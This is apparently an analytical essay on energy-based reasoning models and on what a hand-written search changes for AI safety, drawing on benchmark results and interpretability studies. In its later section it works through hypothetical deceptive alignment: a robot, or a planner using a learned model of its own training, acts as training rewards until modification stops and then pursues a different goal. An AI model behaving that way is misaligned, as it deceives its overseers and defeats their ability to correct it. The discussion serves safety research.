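In *Generalizable Reasoning through Compositional Energy Minimization*, Oarga and Du (2025) trained energy functions on single constraints and added them up to solve whole problems. One problem was to place eight queens on a chessboard so that no two share a row, column or diagonal. They trained an energy function on the rows of one solved board so that valid rows had low energy. They then applied it to every row, column and diagonal of an empty board and searched for a placement with low total energy. Of 100 attempts, 97 produced a valid board.

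They also tried 3-SAT, in which the program has to set each variable to true or false so that every clause in a list holds. A clause holds if at least one of its three conditions is met. They trained the energy to recognize values that satisfy a single clause, and the program added one copy for each clause in the problem. With 20 variables and 91 clauses, the program solved 57 of 100 problems through addition alone, and 91 of the 100 after Oarga and Du trained the sum further on complete solutions. They explain that the further training was necessary because a sum of many slightly inaccurate energies can give an invalid solution lower energy than a valid one.

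Even 57 is hard to explain on the parameterization reading. The energy function had been trained on individual clauses, and that stage of training did not adjust its slopes to the path a search through 91 clauses would take. It must have learned something about whether a clause holds that does not depend on a particular search. After the further training, which used problems with at most 20 variables, the system also solved 43 of 100 problems with 50 variables and 218 clauses.

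These energies did not come from unrolled training, though. Oarga and Du used one loss that sets the slopes directly and another that compares correct and incorrect candidates, an approach they took from *Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Diffusion*. Both losses mattered, since the system placed eight queens correctly in 6 of 100 attempts with the slope loss alone and in none with the comparison loss alone. Their results show that an energy can keep its meaning when added to others, but an energy from unrolled training might not.

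Roketlishvili, Semenov and colleagues (2026), in *Convex Compositional Reasoning Models*, report that when they ran Oarga and Du's published code, it solved 75 of 100 boards instead of 97. They also explain why adding energies can fail even when each energy is accurate. One of their examples has this form:

E = (y² − 1)² + 0.1(y − 1)²

The first term is lowest at both 1 and −1, and the second is lowest at 1, so their sum, the energy, is lowest at 1, where it is zero. But the energy also has a local minimum of 0.39 near −0.95, and a descent that starts at −1 ends there. This is a search failure, since the energy is correctly lower at 1.

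Roketlishvili and colleagues restricted the network so that each energy is convex and has no separate valleys. A sum of convex energies is also convex. They trained on an 8×8 board, and the same energy also worked on boards from 7×7 to 10×10. With 64 starting points, it solved all 100 of the 8×8 boards.

Another difficulty is that the energy function is convex, so if two valid boards both have the lowest possible energy, every mixture of them does too, including one with half a queen in each of two squares. The program may therefore have to round a low-energy result to get a board, and rounding can introduce mistakes. On a graph-coloring task, in which connected points must have different colors, the method left only 2.2 conflicts per graph on small random graphs, but it colored only 29 of 100 without any conflict.

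A failed sum can also come from mismatched scales. Dai and Du point out that energies trained separately have no common unit. If one energy ranges from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 1,000, the first will have almost no effect on the search, however accurate it is. Someone has to weight the energies before adding them, and poor weights can make two good energies look incompatible.

### Replacing the search

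Oarga and Du also compared several searches on the same kind of energy. The best was Parallel Energy Minimization, which moves many candidates at once. At every step, it copies those with low energy, discards many of those with high energy, adds noise and moves each one down the energy slope. On a board with four queens, it found a valid arrangement in 99 of 100 attempts with eight candidates, while five other methods, including ordinary noisy descent, succeeded in 5 to 12.

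The energy may have been right even though the answers depended heavily on the search, because the weaker methods may have become stuck. That dependence is therefore not clear support for the parameterization reading. On the larger board with eight queens, raising the number of candidates from 8 to 1,024 increased the number of valid results from 9 to 97. Repeatedly keeping the low-energy candidates would help little if low energy had nothing to do with valid boards.

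The test is therefore more informative when two searches agree than when they disagree. Roketlishvili and colleagues found agreement. They trained an energy by backpropagating through one search, a form of gradient descent that keeps the candidate within the allowed region, and then ran Parallel Energy Minimization on the same energy. On 10×10 boards, Parallel Energy Minimization with 128 candidates matched the first search with 32 starting points.

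Convexity makes this agreement less surprising, because two searches that both converge must reach equally low energy. Both searches also follow slopes, so a stronger test would be a method that used only the energy's values, like the sampling search that Amos and Yarats used in training. If such a search found the same answers as gradient descent, the agreement could not come from layers that both searches share.

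Three of the seven tests therefore give the best evidence against the parameterization reading: replacing the search, choosing by energy and adding a second energy. Each test takes the energy out of the layers it helped to define and uses it for something else, so an energy with no meaning outside those layers should fail all three.

### Why no single test separates a heuristic from a goal

An energy function that passes all of these tests could still be either a heuristic or a goal. On both readings the search looks for low energy, so changes to the search have the same effect.

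Good results from choosing answers by energy don't favor the heuristic reading. They show that low energy is good evidence of a correct answer, but a system with low energy as its goal would get the same results if that goal agreed with the task. Chen and colleagues' results show that low energy and correctness agree closely on puzzles like those in training, as we would expect on either reading.

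Cases where the learned energy doesn't match the task are more useful, and Chen and colleagues describe one. Their first energy function for mazes added up a number for every cell, and these numbers could be negative. Training gave negative numbers to cells on the path, so a longer path could have lower energy than a shorter one, although the task was to find the shortest. They changed the formula so that no cell could contribute a negative number, and the new energy function discouraged detours.

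The first energy was a poor estimate of path quality on the heuristic reading, but an accurate statement of the wrong goal on the goal reading. The researchers treated it as an estimate because they knew the task and could correct the formula. The program couldn't check the formula against the task, so it would have returned a detour if that had the lowest energy of the paths it found.

Editing the energy is the most direct way to show that the energy controls the output, but it doesn't settle this question either. Suppose someone edits AlphaZero's network so that its value estimate, v, rises by 0.3 whenever the program has a knight near the center. In the opening, the program would start moving its knights there. Similarly, if someone edited a Sudoku energy to favor grids with a 5 in the top left corner, the Sudoku program would start returning such grids. The two results look alike, even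 though v is a heuristic for winning and the Sudoku energy serves no further objective.

Near the end of a chess game, the edit would have less and less effect as more of the scores came from the rules, whereas in the Sudoku program it would have the same effect on every puzzle.

To tell a heuristic from a goal, a researcher has to make the energy function favor a candidate that is clearly worse by some further standard, then observe the system where that standard could correct the choice. The system must already use that standard, because adding a rule checker would change the program. If the output still follows the energy, nothing in the system overrides it.

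Sometimes a standard is only partly available. Oarga and Du's program turns its result into a board by placing one queen at a time until two queens conflict. The rules can therefore prevent a wrong placement, which corrects part of the answer, but the program doesn't use the conflict to correct the energy or search for a better board.

This two-step test can show that the energy determines a system's final output. Whether the energy is therefore a goal depends on whether a goal requires anything more, such as choosing actions for their consequences, and experiments on a Sudoku solver cannot answer that question.

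### Tests still to run

Chen and colleagues did not run four of the seven tests: replacing the search, disturbing it strongly midway, adding a second energy and editing a trained energy. Their maze result comes closest to an edit, but they changed the formula and trained a new model, so the new behavior could have come from any part of that model.

An easy test would be to disturb the search strongly by replacing the current state, halfway through a puzzle, with one that gives a complete but wrong grid, and then letting the program continue. The random noise in training moves the state by small amounts in all directions, whereas this would move it to what looks like a finished answer. If the search still reached the correct grid, the energy would have to slope in the right direction even at the wrong one.

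Adding a second energy would work best on a puzzle with several solutions. Chen and colleagues also trained a model to complete boards with eight queens. Given 20 attempts per board, it found 98.1% of the solutions it could have found in that many. A researcher could add a small energy that favors a queen in one square. If the first energy measures how well a board fits the rules, the search should return valid boards with a queen in that square whenever one exists. If the energy works only as a set of layers, the addition should produce invalid boards or have no consistent effect.

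This energy scores internal states, and many different states can give the same board, so a low energy for one state does not mean that every state with the same board has low energy. An edit would therefore have to work back through the readout to target a feature of the board, instead of changing the energy of a single state. For the queens and graph-coloring tasks, Chen and colleagues already construct states that give a chosen solution, so it should be possible to compare the energies of chosen boards.

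Choosing answers by energy also needs a harder test. The Sudoku results use at most eight candidates per puzzle, all produced by descent on the same energy. A researcher could instead search millions of states for the one with the lowest energy, including states that descent might not reach. If that state still gave the correct grid, low energy would be a good guide to correctness well beyond the answers that descent produces. If it gave a wrong grid, the high accuracy so far would depend on descent never having found that state.

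## What does a hand-written search change for safety?

Hubinger and colleagues suggested that a hand-written search could make a learned one less likely. Readers countered that the objective could still be wrong, and Mikulik replied that programmers would have more control over it, as long as no second search developed inside the network. His reply is much stronger for some energy functions than for others.

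### Does a hand-written search make a learned one less likely?

Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model to explain when training produces a search. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. Training has P bits to spend on a task that comes in N versions, each of which needs its own strategy. If it spends them all on adjusting the network's responses, each version gets P/N bits. It can instead spend f(x) of them on building a search that supplies x bits for every version. Each version then gets

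(P − f(x)) / N + x

As N grows, the first term shrinks and the second stays the same, so varied tasks favor a learned search.

The model has no hand-written search, but we can add one that supplies h bits. Suppose P is 1,000, N is 100, h is 20, and a learned search uses 400 and supplies 25 bits. The table shows the bits for each version of the task.

| | No learned search | Learned search |
|---|---|---|
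| **No hand-written search** | 10 | 31 |
| **Hand-written search** | 30 | 51 |

The learned search adds 21 bits in both rows, so the hand-written search does not make it less useful. The argument therefore needs a further assumption, such as a point beyond which more optimization stops improving the result. For example, if the task needs only 30 bits, a system with a hand-written search gains nothing from a learned one.

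In Sudoku, further search stops helping once the program finds the correct answer, because no answer is better. In chess, a program that trains against itself always faces an opponent of its own strength, so further search may keep helping. The hand-written search and a learned search could also find the same moves, in which case having one makes the other less useful, as Hubinger and colleagues expected.

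### How much access do programmers get?

An example from Hubinger and colleagues shows what programmers gain when they can train the objective separately. Pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends on the lamp. A system that maximizes button presses and one that maximizes light behave identically, since both press the button as often as they can. The reward's timing could distinguish the two objectives, because the reward arrives with the light, but training that scores only behavior can't use that timing.

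With a hand-written search, programmers could train the objective network to predict the reward at each moment. A network that gave high scores to button presses would be wrong for ten seconds after each press, and training would correct it. The objection is therefore incomplete, because a hand-written search can remove one cause of a bad objective.

But programmers get this benefit only if they train the energy directly. Unrolled training scores the candidate at the end of the descent, so it discards the same information. Direct training also can't determine what the data don't, as with the two energies that agreed at 0, 1 and 2.

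Once programmers know which function is the objective, they can also compare it with what they want. Hubinger and colleagues describe earlier work that plotted a learned reward against the true reward for the same sequences of behavior. If one rises whenever the other does, that suggests alignment. A researcher could plot a learned energy the same way, using candidates of known quality. If the search were learned too, the researcher would first have to find the objective in the network's weights.

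Such a plot covers only the candidates that someone thought to include. A Sudoku with 56 blank cells has more than 10⁵³ possible fillings, so a researcher can compute the energy of any one of them but not of all of them. The search selects for low energy, so it favors any wrong filling that has low energy, including those missing from the plot.

Programmers can also restrict the energy's form. Chen and colleagues stopped cells in a maze from contributing negative energy, and Roketlishvili and colleagues made their energies convex. Each restriction rules out a particular known mistake but can leave others. A convex energy, for example, can still be lowest at the wrong answer.

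Some experimental evidence suggests that a visible search makes a system easier to predict. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) trained four agents on Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. They then trained other networks to predict each agent's next five actions, and counted a prediction as correct only if all five were right.

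For MuZero, the predictor's accuracy rose from 40% to 87% when it could read the sequence of moves the tree search had visited most. Accuracy rose by a similar amount for Thinker, an agent that learns how to use an explicit model of the game to plan. For DRC, a network with no explicit model or planning algorithm, access to the internal numbers improved accuracy only moderately.

Thinker's result suggests that the form of the plan matters more than who wrote the search. A plan made of predicted positions and moves is easier to use than one stored in a network's internal numbers. Predicting five moves in a familiar game is also much easier than working out what an objective favors in an unfamiliar situation.

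### A search inside the energy

Mikulik's reply assumed that no further search develops inside the system's parts, but one could. For example, the energy could be E = ‖y − f(x)‖² / (2σ²), where f is a network that solves the Sudoku with a search of its own. The energy then measures how far a candidate y is from f's solution, and the hand-written descent only moves the candidate to that solution. If f selected its solution by some other criterion, programmers could see that the energy was lowest at f(x), but they would not have access to the objective f used to choose that grid.

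Search is more useful to a network when candidates are hard to judge. A program can check a completed Sudoku just by looking for repeated digits in the 27 rows, columns and boxes. Whether a chess position is good depends on what can happen next, so looking ahead would help a network evaluate it.

A hand-written search may evaluate the energy hundreds of times for a single answer, which gives programmers a strong reason to keep the network small and fast. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that penalizing computing time makes a learned search less likely but a proxy objective more likely, because an objective based on simple features that usually accompany good results is faster to compute. They compare this to a child who avoids stubbing a toe because it hurts, without working out how the injury might affect reproduction twenty years later. By this argument, a fast energy function is less likely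 to contain a search but more likely to be pseudo-aligned.

The closest evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that, like AlphaZero, combines a learned network with a hand-written tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies how the network chooses a move with the tree search switched off. It uses about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one does not.

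They found that the network represents the player's second move before it chooses the first. A probe, a small model that reads the network's internal numbers, predicted the square where the second move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a copy of the network with random weights.

The network also uses this information. Jenner and colleagues replaced the internal numbers for that square with numbers from a slightly different position. On average, this lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88, enough to reduce a 50% probability to 13%. The largest effect from any square not involved in the puzzle's key moves or in the altered position averaged only 0.55 across puzzles.

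A hand-written search therefore doesn't prevent a network from learning to look ahead. In Leela's case, the search may even have encouraged this, because the network learned to predict the results of tree searches by an earlier version, and looking ahead helps with that. Most of the energy-based models in earlier sections learned from correct answers instead.

Look-ahead is also less than a full search. Jenner and colleagues studied one line of play at a time and did not test whether the network compares several. They examined how the network chooses moves, not how it scores the position, and the score is the output most like an energy. The two outputs share most of the network, so the score could depend on the same look-ahead, but a separate experiment would be needed to test this.

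Even when researchers find such a mechanism, it may not determine the output. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move ranked first in a middle layer of the network but not in its final output. Look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles, but the later layers had a bias toward cautious moves over sacrifices. When the researchers weakened that bias, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

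In 97.0% of these puzzles, the network scored the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move it chose. With enough simulations, the complete program found the correct moves. The hand-written search thus corrected the network by applying its scores more consistently than the network did.

### A network that learned to plan

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examines a case where training produced the search as well. A DRC network with 1.28 million parameters learned Sokoban from rewards alone. In Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible. The network received 10 points for solving a level and 1 for each box it put on a target. It lost 1 for each box it moved off a target and 0.1 for every step.

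The agent's behavior suggested that it was planning. It often paced around at the start of a level before touching a box. When researchers showed it the first position ten times before letting it move, its solve rate rose by 4.7%.

Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 of the network's memory channels by hand to find the plans. Each channel is a grid of numbers laid out like the board. They classified 59 as path channels, most of which represent movement in one direction. For example, a high number in a "right" channel means a box on that square will later move right.

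They tested this interpretation by erasing the information the channels carried over from earlier steps. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Because there were more path channels, they also erased a random 37 of them, and the solve rate still fell by 41.3%. In another test, they changed the numbers in the box and agent channels to make the agent take a different action, which worked 88.1% of the time.

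They then read the network's weights to see how it builds a plan:

1. It starts short paths at the boxes and the targets.
2. It extends these paths square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. The weights that do this form part of a transition model, because they encode where each move leads.
3. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it so that another can replace it.
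4. Where two directions compete on the same square, the one with the higher number suppresses the other.

To check the last step, the researchers used a level with two equally good paths and deleted the connections between the competing directions. Both paths then stayed active.

The numbers in the path channels thus help determine which plan the network follows. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call them "sort of a value function" in their 2026 conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*. The numbers differ from the reward, which subtracts 0.1 points for each step, because they do not reflect path length. The network still usually takes the shorter path, because that path reaches the box first. The researchers used this knowledge to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

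Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer whose value function differs from the reward in harmless ways. They have good evidence of planning, but the objective is harder to identify. The network uses the same numbers to store the plan and to rate it, and its preference for short paths comes from the timing of the search. Nobody can isolate one function and run a different search on it, as programmers can with an energy function.

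The study also shows that knowing where an objective is may help very little. The researchers inspected every channel by hand but could not interpret 21 of them, and they describe their account of the network as partial. The Sudoku energy of Chen and colleagues has more parameters than the whole Sokoban network. Its location is obvious from the code, but understanding what it computes would be a job of similar size.

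### Pseudo-alignment and deceptive alignment

A learned energy function can be pseudo-aligned even if the search that uses it is hand-written. Hubinger and colleagues describe a cleaning robot that maximizes the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. In training, the easiest way to do this is to clean the floor. Later, the robot discovers that it can vacuum up the soil in a potted plant. A robot with a learned cost function and a hand-written planner could discover the same thing, and would do so sooner with a better planner.

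Deceptive alignment requires more than a flawed objective. A deceptively aligned system has the wrong objective but does what training rewards, so that training leaves its objective alone. Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions for this:

- The system's objective must extend beyond the next update to its parameters.
- The system must have some model of what training is selecting for.
- It must expect the threat of modification to end.

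In their example, training rewards a robot for reaching corner A of a grid, but the robot's objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. Training can modify the robot only after the first and second of its five runs. If the robot goes to B on the first run, training changes its objective and it goes to A from then on. If it goes to A on the first two runs, training leaves it alone, and it can go to B on the last three.

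An energy function for Sudoku meets none of the conditions, because its value doesn't depend on anything that happens after the program returns an answer. If the energy is lowest at a wrong grid for a training puzzle, a good search returns that grid and training can correct the energy, so the mistakes that remain are those that training never exposes.

But a planner could meet all three conditions without a learned search. Suppose its energy is C(M(x, y)), where the model M predicts all five runs, including how training affects the robot, and the cost C is minus the number of visits to B.

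| Plan | Outcome that M predicts | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Go to B at once | B, A, A, A, A | −1 |
| Go to A twice, then to B | A, A, B, B, B | −3 |

An ordinary tree search would choose the second plan. The programmers would have written the search that found the deception, but the stake in the outcome would be in C and the knowledge of training would be in M.

They could also prevent it by limiting M to a single run, or by calculating the cost only from events within that run. If they could read M's predictions, they might notice the switch from A to B in the plan. These are advantages over a system in which training produced the search, the model and the objective together.

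The safety advantages of a hand-written search disappear if a plan to behave differently after training forms inside the energy network. The network would need its own objective, a way to plan for it, and information about its training, which could come from its inputs. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a system that forecasts technology stocks and learns about its own situation from data on AI. An energy network that scores text could encounter similar data. It could then give low energy to good answers during training and to different answers later, and checking the training examples would not reveal the problem.

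Leela's look-ahead is far from this. It extends a few moves into a chess game, and there is no sign that it concerns the network's own training. The Sokoban network also plans, but only over paths on a board.

A system can also contain other learned parts, such as a language model that proposes the candidates. That model could be deceptively aligned even though the energy is not. The energy might rule out some of the model's bad proposals, but only those it scores correctly.

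### Developers' claims

Logical Intelligence develops energy-based reasoning models and has named LeCun founding chair of its Technical Research Board. The company presents its model Kona as a way to control other AI systems. In its design, language models handle conversation and Kona determines which actions to allow. According to the company's *Kona 1.0*, the model enforces constraints instead of predicting likely outcomes, and "replaces trust with proof".

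A low learned energy cannot by itself prove that a candidate obeys a rule. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview with James Manyika, LeCun says low energy indicates that the candidate is close to the training data.

The company's Aleph software does work with proofs. It coordinates Kona, language models and other tools, and it achieved a near-perfect score on PutnamBench, a set of difficult mathematics problems with formally verifiable solutions. But the guarantee that a proof is correct comes from the program that checks it, and would be equally strong if a language model had written the proof without an energy function.

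Logical Intelligence's *Energy-Based Models for Reasoning, LLMs for the Interface* (2026) argues that a language model may detect only at the end that a long chain of reasoning has failed, while an energy function can score unfinished reasoning. The company says that Kona can identify which constraint is broken and which step broke it.

Whether the energy can identify a broken constraint depends on how it is built. A single number can't, although its slope shows which changes to the candidate would lower it. An energy that adds up separate terms is more informative. In Oarga and Du's 3-SAT program, for example, a high term would point to a particular clause, though the diagnosis is only as reliable as the learned term. The company's post gives no figures for how often Kona identifies the right constraint.

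How the company uses the energy also matters. A search for the lowest-energy action is more likely to pick a bad action with mistakenly low energy than a program that only rejects high-energy actions is, so the same network could be useful as a filter but dangerous as an objective.

Kona also reasons in lists of numbers instead of words. The company regards this as an advantage because the model can use gradients to make small corrections anywhere in its reasoning. But people can't read those numbers directly, which makes oversight harder. In the Sokoban experiments of Chung and colleagues, explicit plans helped much more with prediction than a network's internal numbers did. Kona's visible energy would therefore make it easy to oversee only if someone could also translate its intermediate states into a form people understand.
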